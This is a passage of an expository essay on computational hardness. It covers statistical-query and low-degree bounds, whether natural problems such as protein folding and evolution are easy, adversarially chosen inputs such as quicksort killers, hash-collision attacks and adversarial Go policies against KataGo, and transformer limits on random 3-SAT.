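For a restricted class of learners, hardness is proved without any assumption. In the *statistical query* model, introduced by Kearns in 1993, the learner has no access to individual examples. It submits a function of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average with an error of up to τ. For parities over n uniformly random bits, the squared correlations of any one query with the 2ⁿ possible secret parities add up to at most 1. So for all but at most 1/τ² secrets, the reply can be the average the learner would get if the labels were random. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each such reply rules out at most a million of about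 10³⁰ secrets, so the learner needs around 10²⁴ queries.

This matters for neural networks because training usually follows a *gradient*, which is an average over examples of how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. With large batches and limited precision, each entry of the gradient is close to a statistical query. Training a network with 10¹² parameters therefore uses 10¹² queries per step, and at this precision, learning a typical 100-bit parity would take about 10¹² steps.

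The bound applies even to noiseless parities, which Gaussian elimination solves easily, so it does not limit what a computer can learn by other means. Gradients from single examples at high precision can reveal more than a statistical query. The bound also requires the secret to be one of a very large number of almost unrelated possibilities. If the learner knows that only three of 100 positions matter, just 161,700 candidates remain. If the training examples show the running parity after each bit, every step depends on at most two earlier values and is easy to learn.

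### Low-degree tests

Proving lower bounds for one family of algorithms at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for a single test that predicts when a hidden structure is hard to find. The most popular one uses *low-degree polynomials*, which also appeared in the discussion of random k-SAT. For a distribution P with a hidden structure and a distribution Q of pure noise, the *low-degree advantage* is

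max over polynomials f of degree at most D of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / √Var_Q[f].

The low-degree method measures how far the hidden structure can shift a polynomial's average, in units of its random variation. The number of lines in a graph is a polynomial of degree 1, and in a random graph with 10,000 points its standard deviation is about 3,535. A hidden clique of 40 points adds 390 lines on average, a shift of 0.11 standard deviations, while a clique of 400 shifts the count by about 11 standard deviations. Counting triangles, which has degree 3, hardly helps, as the clique of 40 again causes a shift of only about 0.11 standard deviations.

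Degrees up to about log n matter because they cover many spectral methods. These methods detect a signal from the largest *eigenvalue* of a matrix, which measures how strongly the matrix stretches some direction. Raising the matrix to a high power makes this eigenvalue dominate the others. If 10,000 ordinary eigenvalues are at most 1 and the signal's eigenvalue is 1.1, a power of about 100 is enough.

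Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that if the advantage stays bounded for polynomials of degree slightly above log n, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect the structure. The conjecture requires that the noise be independent and that the hidden structure not favour any labelling of the points. It also claims hardness only after a small random part of the data has been replaced with noise. This last condition was meant to exclude methods that a little noise can break, such as Gaussian elimination. Wein lists dozens of problems, including planted clique, where low-degree polynomials fail at about the same point as the best known algorithms.

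*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) disproves a broader form of the conjecture, which ties higher degrees to longer running times. The counterexample is a graph with an error-correcting code hidden in it. Any moderately large set of the graph's possible edges looks exactly like independent coin tosses, so the advantage is zero up to a degree of almost n. Yet a decoding algorithm can detect the code despite the noise in time n^(O(log n)), far less than the conjecture allowed.

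*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the remaining, polynomial-time version with a different code. Mao's test picks a few reference points and about √n others, and records which reference points each of the others is joined to. It then multiplies these bits together in small groups and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the resulting columns are linearly independent. They almost always are in a random graph. In the planted graph, the noise-free columns all come from a few simple polynomials, so they are linearly dependent, and enough of them survive a small amount of noise for the test to work. Noise was supposed to make Gaussian elimination fail. Mao developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT models and says he verified every proof himself.

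*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) adds a less symmetric example, in which a polynomial-time algorithm solves noisy parity equations that were predicted to be exponentially hard based on low-degree tests. All three examples contain deliberately added algebraic structure. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude such structure when an algorithm can still detect it through noise, but nobody has found a natural way to state this exclusion precisely.

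For some simpler problems, there is now proof that when low-degree tests fail, other methods fail too. In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) studied distributions over bit strings that stay the same however the bits are reordered. They proved that if low-degree polynomials can't tell such a distribution from coin tosses, then no method can once a little noise is added, however long it runs. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) proves a similar result for structures of small treewidth hidden in sparse random graphs. Neither result covers a clique hidden in a dense random graph, which is detectable in principle, so the question is only how long detection takes.

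## Whether problems in nature and society are typically easy

Cryptographers choose hard problems on purpose, but most of the problems that people, animals and firms face have other origins. Many researchers therefore expect them to be easier. Their argument has three premises:

- Real problems come from physical processes, evolution or human design.
- These processes leave structure in the problems, such as parts that barely affect one another.
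- Structure of this kind makes problems easy.

There is good evidence for structure. The step from structure to ease is much less secure.

### Reasons to expect structure

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that complex things that arise gradually will mostly consist of parts within parts. He gave the example of a watchmaker whose unfinished 1,000-part watch falls apart at every interruption. If each step has a 1 per cent risk of interruption, a watch takes about 2.3 million steps on average. A watchmaker who builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit and so on, needs only about 1,200. Simon called systems built from parts in this way *nearly decomposable*, because the interactions within a part are much stronger than those between parts.

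Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue that neural networks of modest size can learn so much partly because the energy of a physical system is often a sum of simple terms that each involve a few neighbours. A rule of that form that scores every black-and-white image on a square grid of 1,000 pixels needs only about 3,000 numbers, whereas most rules for scoring those 2¹⁰⁰⁰ images have no description much shorter than a full list of the scores. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likewise attributes much of deep learning's success to locality and to the way complex data are built from simpler pieces.

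No-free-lunch theorems imply that learning problems would typically be hard if every way of labelling the data were equally likely. Suppose a learner sees a label, 0 or 1, for seven of the eight three-bit strings and has to predict the last label. If all 256 labellings are equally likely, the last label is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no learner can do better than guess. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) argues that this doesn't matter in practice because real problems don't look like that. Ordinary software can compress an English novel of a million characters to less than half its size, but fewer than one in 2^4,000,000 strings of that length can be compressed that much. When data is this regular, a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn well.

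But a problem that is easy to describe can still be hard to solve. The pigeonhole formulas can be described in one sentence, but their resolution proofs are exponentially long. SAT also stays NP-hard on formulas that split into nearly separate communities, a structure similar to that of Simon's systems.

### Magnets and soap films

A *spin glass* is a material whose atoms act as small magnets. Some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point in opposite ways. In a triangle where every pair favours opposite directions, at least one pair must point the same way. The energy is a sum of simple terms for pairs, as in Lin and colleagues' argument, yet Barahona proved that finding the arrangement with the lowest energy is NP-hard. *Computational Complexity in Physics* notes that the problem is in P for a flat grid and becomes NP-complete with one extra layer,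 although the extra layer presumably makes little difference to how the material behaves. When real spin glasses cool, they get stuck in arrangements that do not have the lowest energy, and they keep changing slowly for as long as they are observed.

If two glass plates with pegs between them are dipped in soapy water, the soap film that forms tends to join the pegs by a short network. Finding the shortest network, called a *Steiner tree*, is NP-hard. Bringsjord and Taylor argued in *P=NP* that soap finds it quickly and a computer can simulate soap, so P must equal NP.

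The film may not form the shortest network, though. With four pegs at the corners of a rectangle 12 cm wide and 10 cm high, the shortest network has two junctions joined by a horizontal line and is 29.3 cm long. A similar network with a vertical middle line is 30.8 cm long, but a film can settle into it because no small movement of the junctions makes the network shorter.

In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson describes testing soap films with three to seven copper pegs. The film usually found the shortest network connecting three or four pegs, but it often failed with more. Dipping the same pegs twice could produce different networks, some of which left a peg unconnected. Even with four or five pegs, the film sometimes took ten seconds to settle. This was a home experiment, but it is enough to show that soap film does not reliably find the shortest network.

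### Proteins that fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins must fold into a particular shape to work. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Many proteins nevertheless fold in less than a second.

In the *HP model*, a simplified version of protein folding, the chain lies on a grid and each amino acid either repels water (H) or does not (P). The best fold puts the most pairs of Hs next to each other, not counting pairs that are already neighbours in the chain. In 1998, one group proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard on two-dimensional grids, and another proved the same for three-dimensional grids.

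Not every chain has a single best fold. On a flat grid, the best fold for HPPH is a U, which brings its two Hs together. HPPP has only one H, so all its folds are equally good. A cell that needs a protein with a definite shape can use the first chain but not the second. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* concludes from theory and experiments that only a small fraction of amino acid sequences fold reliably.

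Aaronson suggests that evolution selected proteins that do not get stuck in bad shapes, because an organism that relies on an unpredictable protein is at a disadvantage. The selection is imperfect, since prions misfold and cause disease. He adds that if someone built a protein to encode a hard 3-SAT formula, there would be no particular reason for it to fold quickly or correctly.

In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. It had learned from known structures and used related sequences from other species. Its success shows that computers can predict the shapes of natural proteins, but is little evidence that they could do so for arbitrary chains of amino acids.

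### Climbs that evolution cannot finish

Evolution by natural selection is a kind of search. A *fitness landscape* assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. In the simplest models, a genotype is a string of n bits, and each step changes one bit and must raise fitness. A population may get stuck on a *local peak*, where changing any one bit lowers fitness. It may also need exponentially many steps to reach even a local peak.

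*Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) examines how the length of the climb depends on which genes interact. If none of the n genes interact, each changes at most once, so the climb takes at most n steps. If the graph of interacting pairs is a tree, the climb takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 genes. But slightly more complex graphs allow climbs of exponential length.

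Some of those climbs have shortcuts, so *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs landscapes in which every upward path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. Dynamic programming can find the best genotype in these landscapes quickly, because it has to compare at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations at a time. This structure does not help evolution, which can only move uphill one change at a time.

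Real populations probably don't face climbs this long. If fitness rises at every one of exponentially many steps, most of the gains must be extremely small, and selection has little effect on advantages much smaller than one divided by the population size. In a population of a million, if each useful step must raise fitness by at least a millionth, fitness doubles within about 700,000 steps. This limit on useful steps does not grow exponentially with the number of genes, but it still allows very long climbs. Lenski's laboratory populations of *E. coli* bacteria were still getting fitter after 50,000 generations in constant conditions. Kaznatcheev has argued that hard landscapes would produce such open-ended improvement, but a large supply of small improvements that arise slowly would look much the same.

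Whether evolving populations get stuck is easier to study. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, varied eight positions in the DNA where three bacterial proteins attach to control genes. They reliably measured about 32,000 to 43,000 of the 65,536 possible sequences for each protein. Each landscape had more than 2,000 peaks, and about 10 per cent of simulated populations reached one with strong control. This was significantly more than on comparable random landscapes, but most populations still failed. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, also report that rugged landscapes can have widely accessible peaks.

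Another popular explanation of how minds cope with intractable problems is that evolution has equipped them with shortcuts suited to their surroundings. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that, for three theories of this kind, no efficient algorithm can reliably find suitable shortcuts, even if it searches at random as evolution does. This too is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that our ancestors' surroundings were hard to adapt to. But it means that anyone who appeals to evolution still has to explain why adaptation was feasible.

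### Voters and markets

Computational hardness could be useful in elections. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misstating their preferences. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in 1989 that hardness might prevent this, and described a rule under which it is NP-hard for a voter to work out how to cheat, even if they know all the other votes. The protection requires many candidates, however. A voter can try all 120 rankings of five candidates, but 20 candidates have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings.

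Later work suggests that cheating is usually easy even with many candidates. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that a group of voters can quickly find out which candidates it can elect if there are exactly two it could make win and ranking a candidate higher does not backfire in certain ways. The group puts the current winner at the bottom of its ballots and tries each rival in turn at the top. In their simulations, common voting rules met these conditions in most of the elections that a group could influence.

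Mossel and Rácz proved a more general result in 2012. Suppose everyone votes at random and the voting rule is not close to one that is immune to cheating, such as a dictatorship. Then the chance that some voter can gain by misstating their preferences is at least 1 divided by a polynomial in the numbers of voters and candidates. That chance could still be very small, and real voters do not vote at random. But an election designer can't rely on NP-hardness alone to prevent this cheating.

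The computer scientist Kamal Jain is credited with the remark that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, neither can the market. Prices that balance supply and demand for all goods at once are easy to compute if each buyer's satisfaction is proportional to the amounts they buy, but PPAD-hard to find for some other preferences. In the hard cases, a market might settle on prices that leave some goods in short supply. People may therefore trade without much trouble, but this doesn't show that prices are in equilibrium.

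### When simple inputs are the slow ones

If the world favours simple things, it should be possible to state this as a probability distribution over inputs. The usual choice is the *universal distribution*, which gives a string x a weight of

m(x) = 2^(−K(x)),

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have a much higher weight than a million coin tosses, because a short program can print them.

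This distribution turns out to be a bad one for the optimist. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that under it, the average running time of any algorithm that always stops is at least a fixed fraction of its worst case. The reason is that the worst input of each length has a short description:

1. Take any algorithm A. A short program can run A on all inputs of length n and print the one that takes longest.
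2. This program needs to know only n and A. The slowest input x therefore has K(x) ≤ K(n) + c, where c depends on A but not on n.
3. All inputs of length n together have a weight of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor.
4. The slowest input therefore has at least about 2^(−c) of that weight, and the average time is at least about 2^(−c) times the worst case.

This can happen in practice with the sorting method Quicksort. Its basic version takes about n log n steps on a randomly ordered list but about n² on one that is already sorted. Sorted lists are simple and common, so programmers often use other versions. Li and Vitanyi also conclude that if P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-complete problem runs in polynomial time on average under the universal distribution.

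They argue that this distribution is a better default than the uniform one for someone who knows only that some program generates the inputs. But the fixed fraction can be tiny. If c is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of program text, the theorem guarantees an average of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the worst case. For an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on its worst inputs, that guaranteed average is at most one step until n exceeds 1,000. The theorem also doesn't hold for every simple source of inputs. For example, a program that shuffles lists is a simple source, but basic Quicksort is fast on its output.

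Another weakness is that the short program in the proof takes exponential time, because it tries every input. Nature is unlikely to produce instances that way. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, therefore considered only sources that a fast randomised program can imitate. Let K^p(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within p(|x|) steps, for a polynomial p. Under an assumption about the power of logical circuits, they proved that a yes-or-no problem is easy on average for all these sources exactly when, for every p, some algorithm solves it in time

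2^(O(K^p(x) − K(x) + log |x|)).

The difference K^p(x) − K(x) is small for a sorted list, which has a short, fast description, and for a random list, which has no short description. It is large only if the short descriptions of x take a long time to run, as may happen with the slowest input in the proof above. So if no fast source produces hard instances of a problem, only the unusual inputs for which this difference is large can be hard.

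For NP-complete problems, that condition fails if one-way functions exist, because some fast sources then produce hard instances. Such sources are a more serious objection to the structured-world argument than the universal distribution is, because they need no exponential search. Neither theorem shows whether nature contains many of them.

### The problems people notice

People are more likely to notice the problems they solve than the ones they don't. An engineer may drop a design that the checking software can't handle, and a company may simplify its schedule until someone can plan it. If only one problem in ten were easy and people remembered only the ones they had solved, every problem they remembered would look easy. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) warns that a natural or artificial device that solves many instances of an NP-complete problem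 may fail on others.

*Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) makes a similar point about learning. It claims only that methods based on local features are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution, not that every question about the physical world is local.

Problems look harder in samples that were not selected for success. Few amino acid sequences fold reliably, and only about a tenth of Westmann and colleagues' simulated populations reached a high peak. Even on industrial circuits, which engineers design, a modern SAT solver's running time grew exponentially for about a fifth of the families tested.

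However, filtering can make an agent's problems easier as well as making them look easier. Evolution has removed most of the amino acid chains that do not fold, so a cell's proteins reliably fold as long as the cell keeps making the same ones. A chemist who strings amino acids together at random can't expect the resulting chain to fold.

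## Adversaries who choose the instances

An opponent who gains from an agent's failure will look for problems on which it fails, so the agent's record on typical problems no longer predicts how it will do. Suppose a program is slow on one input in a billion. Users sending ordinary requests will rarely notice, but someone who has found one slow input can send it again and again.

### Slow inputs made to order

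Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item as the *pivot*, comparing every other item with it, and sorting the smaller and the larger items separately in the same way. It is fast if the pivots are usually near the middle of the sorted order. If almost every item is larger than the pivot in each round, each round removes only one or two items, and the number of comparisons grows as n² for a list of n items.

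McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, showed how to make almost any version of quicksort take quadratic time. His program supplies the result of each comparison the sorting routine makes, but at first leaves all the values undecided. When the routine compares two undecided items, the program gives one of them a value just above all those already fixed and below all those still undecided. It guesses which item is the pivot and fixes that one early, so the pivot ends up smaller than nearly all the rest. The results are always consistent with each other, so at the end there is a real list that fits them.

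An adversary who chose the input forced one Unix system's sorting routine to make n²/4 comparisons. For a million items, that is 250 billion comparisons, while a good method needs about 20 million. A routine that chose its pivots more carefully still needed about 0.088n² comparisons.

Hash tables have a similar weakness. A *hash table* stores items in numbered buckets and uses a *hash function* to compute each item's bucket. Finding an item is quick if each bucket holds only a few. If all the items land in one bucket, the program has to compare each new item with every earlier one. With 1,000 buckets, the chance that ten random items all land in the same bucket is 10⁻²⁷.

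Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, produced hash collisions on purpose. In half an hour of computing, they found 46 eight-letter strings that return the hash function of the programming language Perl to its starting state. Joining any three of these strings has the same effect, which gives 46³, or about 97,000, colliding strings. Perl took 6,506 seconds to insert 90,000 of them into a hash table, but less than two seconds to insert the same number of strings aimed at a different version of Perl.

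They also attacked Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders. With less traffic than a dial-up modem can carry, they made it miss 71 per cent of the packets, which would help an intruder avoid detection. The web cache Squid was affected much less, taking 14.6 minutes instead of 10.6 for the same number of requests.

### Random choices as a defence

All these attacks require the opponent to predict what the program will do. research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) notes that most versions of quicksort make no random choices, so their speed depends entirely on the input. Crosby and Wallach recommend *universal hashing*, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family when it starts and keeps the choice secret. The family is designed so that any two different items collide with only a small probability, ideally about one divided by the number of buckets.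 If there are as many buckets as items, each item then shares its bucket with fewer than one other on average, whichever items the attacker has prepared. This average is over the program's own random choices, so it requires no assumptions about the inputs. In one test, the secret function processed 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for the simplest insecure function.

Quicksort with random pivots has a similar guarantee. On any fixed list of 4,096 items, it needs about 57,000 comparisons on average. But McIlroy reports in *antiqsort.c* that his adversary forces it to make 8,388,649. The adversary can do this because it sets the items' values during the sort, in response to the comparisons. The finished list is harmless on a second run because the program will pick different pivots.

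Random choices therefore protect against an opponent who must commit to the input in advance, but not always against an *adaptive* one, who reacts to what the program has already done. An algorithm with good worst-case performance protects against both. Introsort starts as quicksort and switches to heapsort, which is slower but safe, if the splits stay lopsided. The same adversary could make it do only 151,580 comparisons.

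### Yao's principle

In 1977 Andrew Yao found a way to calculate how much random choices can help. A randomised algorithm R is a random choice among deterministic ones. For finite sets of inputs x and deterministic algorithms A, *Yao's principle* states that

min over R of max over x of E[cost(R, x)] = max over D of min over A of E[cost(A, x)],

where D is a distribution over inputs and, on the right, x comes from D. This is the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, applied to a game between a programmer and an opponent. To show that no randomised algorithm does well on every input, it is enough to find one distribution on which every deterministic algorithm does badly.

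In the caching example from the first section, memory holds three of a program's four pages, and an opponent can make any deterministic eviction rule miss every time. If each request is instead chosen at random from the three pages other than the last one requested, every deterministic rule misses one request in three on average, because the last page requested is in memory and the missing page must be one of the other three. By Yao's principle, any randomised rule must therefore miss at least a third of the requests on average on some sequence.

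One randomised rule achieves this bound. It makes a single random choice at the start, so that the missing page is equally likely to be any of the three pages other than the one just requested. After that, whenever it misses, it evicts the previously requested page. If the last request was for A and the next is for B, the missing page is equally likely to be B, C or D. If it was B, A is now missing. Otherwise C or D still is. The missing page is now equally likely to be A, C or D, so the same pattern holds after every request, and an opponent who can't observe the misses never learns more than that.

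This protection can make the rule perform worse on ordinary inputs. If a program alternates between two pages, the rule has a one in three chance of missing every request, whereas evicting the page that has gone unused longest causes at most one miss.

### Hard instances as a routine product

One-way functions let an opponent easily create problems that are infeasible to solve. Ordinary computers do this in a fraction of a second whenever they generate a new encryption key. An agent that had to solve every problem its opponents sent would therefore fail, however well it did on other problems.

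Defenders can use hard instances too. Crosby and Wallach mention *crypto puzzles*, which a server makes a client solve before it does heavy computation for that client. The client might have to find an input whose hash value starts with 20 zeros in binary, which takes about a million attempts, while the server can check the answer with one hash. Defenders can adjust the difficulty so that an honest user barely notices the delay, but someone who sends a million requests has to solve a million puzzles.

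### Learning from an opponent's examples

An adversary can also choose the examples an agent learns from. Suppose a learner is trying to locate a hidden threshold θ between 0 and 1. In each round it sees a number x, predicts whether x is above or below θ, and then hears the answer. Even in this simple problem, an adversary can make every prediction wrong. It presents 1/2 and declares the learner's prediction false. If the learner said "above", θ must be larger than 1/2, so the adversary next presents 3/4, the midpoint of the remaining interval, and continues in the same way. Each answer leaves half of the interval, so some threshold always fits all the answers. A learner that guesses at random will still be wrong half the time on average if the adversary chooses each answer by tossing a coin.

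The adversary needs ever more exact numbers for this. If each x has only 50 binary digits, a learner who always guesses according to the middle of the remaining interval makes at most about 50 errors. Limiting the adversary's aim helps even more. Suppose it may only choose a distribution for each x, with density at most φ, much like the noisy inputs of smoothed analysis. The same learner then does well, for a simple reason:

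1. Each error at least halves the interval that still contains θ, so after k errors its length is at most 2^(−k).
2. Only a number inside that interval can cause another error, and the next x lands there with probability at most φ/2^k.
3. Over T rounds, the expected number of errors is therefore at most k + φT/2^k, for any k.

With T = 1,000 and φ = 10, setting k = 14 gives fewer than 15 errors, compared with 1,000 for the unrestricted adversary. For uniformly random numbers (φ = 1) the bound is 11. The argument also covers an adversary who picks each distribution after seeing everything that has happened so far.

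Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty proved a more general result in 2021. The *VC dimension* d of a class of rules is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds. Against an adaptive adversary with density at most φ, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to order √(T · d · log φ), ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. So any class that is learnable from random examples stays learnable when the adversary can't choose exact points. But the theorem limits regret, not computing time, and their learner tracks a number of rules that grows exponentially with d.

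### Go programs that lose to weak play

The best-studied case of an opponent defeating a learned system that is excellent on average comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program, combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. It learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human in normal play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the whole group, often just one move before. The adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when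 KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

Even so, the adversary is a poor player and loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and, without any computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional should almost never lose.

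If self-play had reached a Nash equilibrium, no opponent could have exploited the program like this. In limit poker, researchers could calculate how much the best possible opponent would win. Go is too large for that calculation, so a successful attack gives only a lower bound on the size of the weakness, and a failed attack shows very little.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but further training of the adversary revived it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly.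 The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each version.

| Version attacked | Attack | Positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
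| Transformer network | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did increase the computing power that attacks needed. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move. One fresh attack on the version with nine rounds of training won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Still, every defence failed against some new adversary, often one that had used much less computing power than the defender. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, but variants that look alike to a human can be new to the network. They suspect that self-play is part of the problem, since a program that meets only its own style has little reason to explore such positions.

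*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs lost to the original adversary much less often. This is weak evidence of robustness because, judging by the published comparison, the adversary was not retrained against this network, as it was to break the other defences.

There is less evidence for 2026. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a former world number one, said in an August livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, beginner-like moves, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. This matches the earlier results, but it is only a claim. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. KataGo released transformer networks in mid-2026, and the analysis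 service AI Sensei says they misread complicated fights less often, but nobody seems to have published a test of the ring attack on them.

KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July with a two-stone head start. According to *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin said he chose that handicap because humans can't beat AI in an even game.

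### What an adversary needs

A worst-case theorem places no limit on the computation an adversary can use to find the worst input. Real opponents, like the agents they face, have limited computing power, and a good agent's weak spots can be hard to find. KataGo was public from 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their attack.

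Opponents also need to know the agent. The Go adversary could query KataGo's network on any position during training and played against a fixed copy. Without retraining, the adversary won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. This kind of training is harder against an agent whose program is secret or keeps changing. But secrecy isn't enough, because human players have used the ring trick successfully against several programs, including one whose code is not public.

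Finally, the opponent has to get enough of the chosen input to the agent. The web server Apache accepts at most 100 header fields per request by default, so a method that takes n² steps on n fields does no harm. A name server that Crosby and Wallach examined stops a lookup after 100 entries in the same bucket. These limits work because hardness results concern large inputs, and the defender decides how large an input to accept.

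Whether an attack is worth preparing depends on how often the attacker can reuse it. Crosby and Wallach's hour of preparation kept a victim's server busy for almost two hours, which is a modest gain against one server. But the same strings work on every server that runs the same version of Perl.

### Where opponents choose the problems

Computer security comes closest to the worst case. Attackers can often get a copy of the software, rehearse in private and try again after a failure, and one flaw they find may work against thousands of identical machines. Competitive games are similar if the opponent can practise against the same program beforehand. An opponent who faces an unfamiliar player in a single match has much less time to search for a weakness.

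In most markets, both sides expect to gain from a trade and have little reason to make it hard to understand, but a seller who knows more than the buyer does have a reason. Around 2010, Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge studied a seller who bundles many loans into financial products and knows which loans are bad. The seller can put extra bad loans into a few of the products. Detecting those products amounts to finding an unusually dense part hidden in a random graph. This problem is related to the planted clique problem, and no efficient method is known for the relevant cases. A buyer who understands this can refuse any product that is too complicated to check.

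In war, the enemy chooses the time and place of an attack and tries to create situations that the defender hasn't prepared for. But enemies rarely have an exact copy of the opposing army to practise on, and they can lose lives and equipment in a failed attempt. They may settle for the first weakness they find, which may be far from the worst. Unlike the buyer of a financial product, the defender usually can't decline the problem.

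## How learned systems perform on hard instance families

A *learned system*, such as a large language model, gets its behaviour from training on data. Given a hard problem, it can answer at once, write out a long chain of reasoning first, or write a program and run it. These methods use very different amounts of computation, so a system that fails with one may succeed with another.

### A fixed number of layers

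Most language models are *transformers*, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers to produce one *token*, a word or part of a word. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel. A longer text adds work within each layer but no more layers, so the number of successive steps used to produce each token stays the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise in 2023 by showing that a circuit of *threshold gates* can simulate a transformer whose internal numbers have limited precision. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates grows polynomially with the length of the text, but the circuit's depth stays constant. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort, but most theorists believe they can't carry out long chains of steps that depend on one another.

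Suppose each of 1,000 numbered boxes contains the number of another box, and the task is to find the box reached by starting at box 1 and following the numbers for 1,000 steps. A circuit can work out all the two-step jumps at once, then all the four-step jumps, and so on, which takes about ten rounds. More boxes and steps require more rounds, so a fixed number of layers is eventually too few. But a transformer that writes down each box number as it goes needs only one look-up per token.

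*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) summarises what is known about the intermediate steps a transformer writes before answering. Without these steps, transformers can't solve 2-SAT in general, under a standard assumption, although 2-SAT is in P. With T steps, they can compute whatever a circuit of T gates can. Writing more steps therefore enlarges the class of problems that a transformer could solve with some setting of its parameters, but these results don't show that training will find that setting.

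Writing out intermediate steps does not free a transformer from worst-case hardness. Each token takes polynomial time to compute, so a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens is a polynomial-time algorithm. If P ≠ NP, it fails on some 3-SAT formulas.

### Random formulas with ten variables

Hazra and colleagues also tested five models on about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables and between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. In one version, each clause became a restaurant guest. For example, x ∨ y ∨ ¬z might become a guest who is happy if the group orders nachos, orders ratatouille or does not order pie. The model had to find an order that made every guest happy or report that none existed.

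Four of the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3) wrote answers of roughly constant length. They did well on formulas with few or many clauses per variable, but their accuracy fell to around 10 per cent near the threshold of about 4.27. The fifth, DeepSeek R1, had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. It also did worse near the threshold, but it was still more accurate there than the other four were on the easy formulas.

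Luck may explain part of the pattern for the first four models. With ten variables, a random assignment satisfies a formula of ten clauses about 26 per cent of the time, but a formula of 43 clauses, close to the threshold, about 0.3 per cent of the time. The four models were indeed more accurate on formulas with more solutions, whereas R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions.

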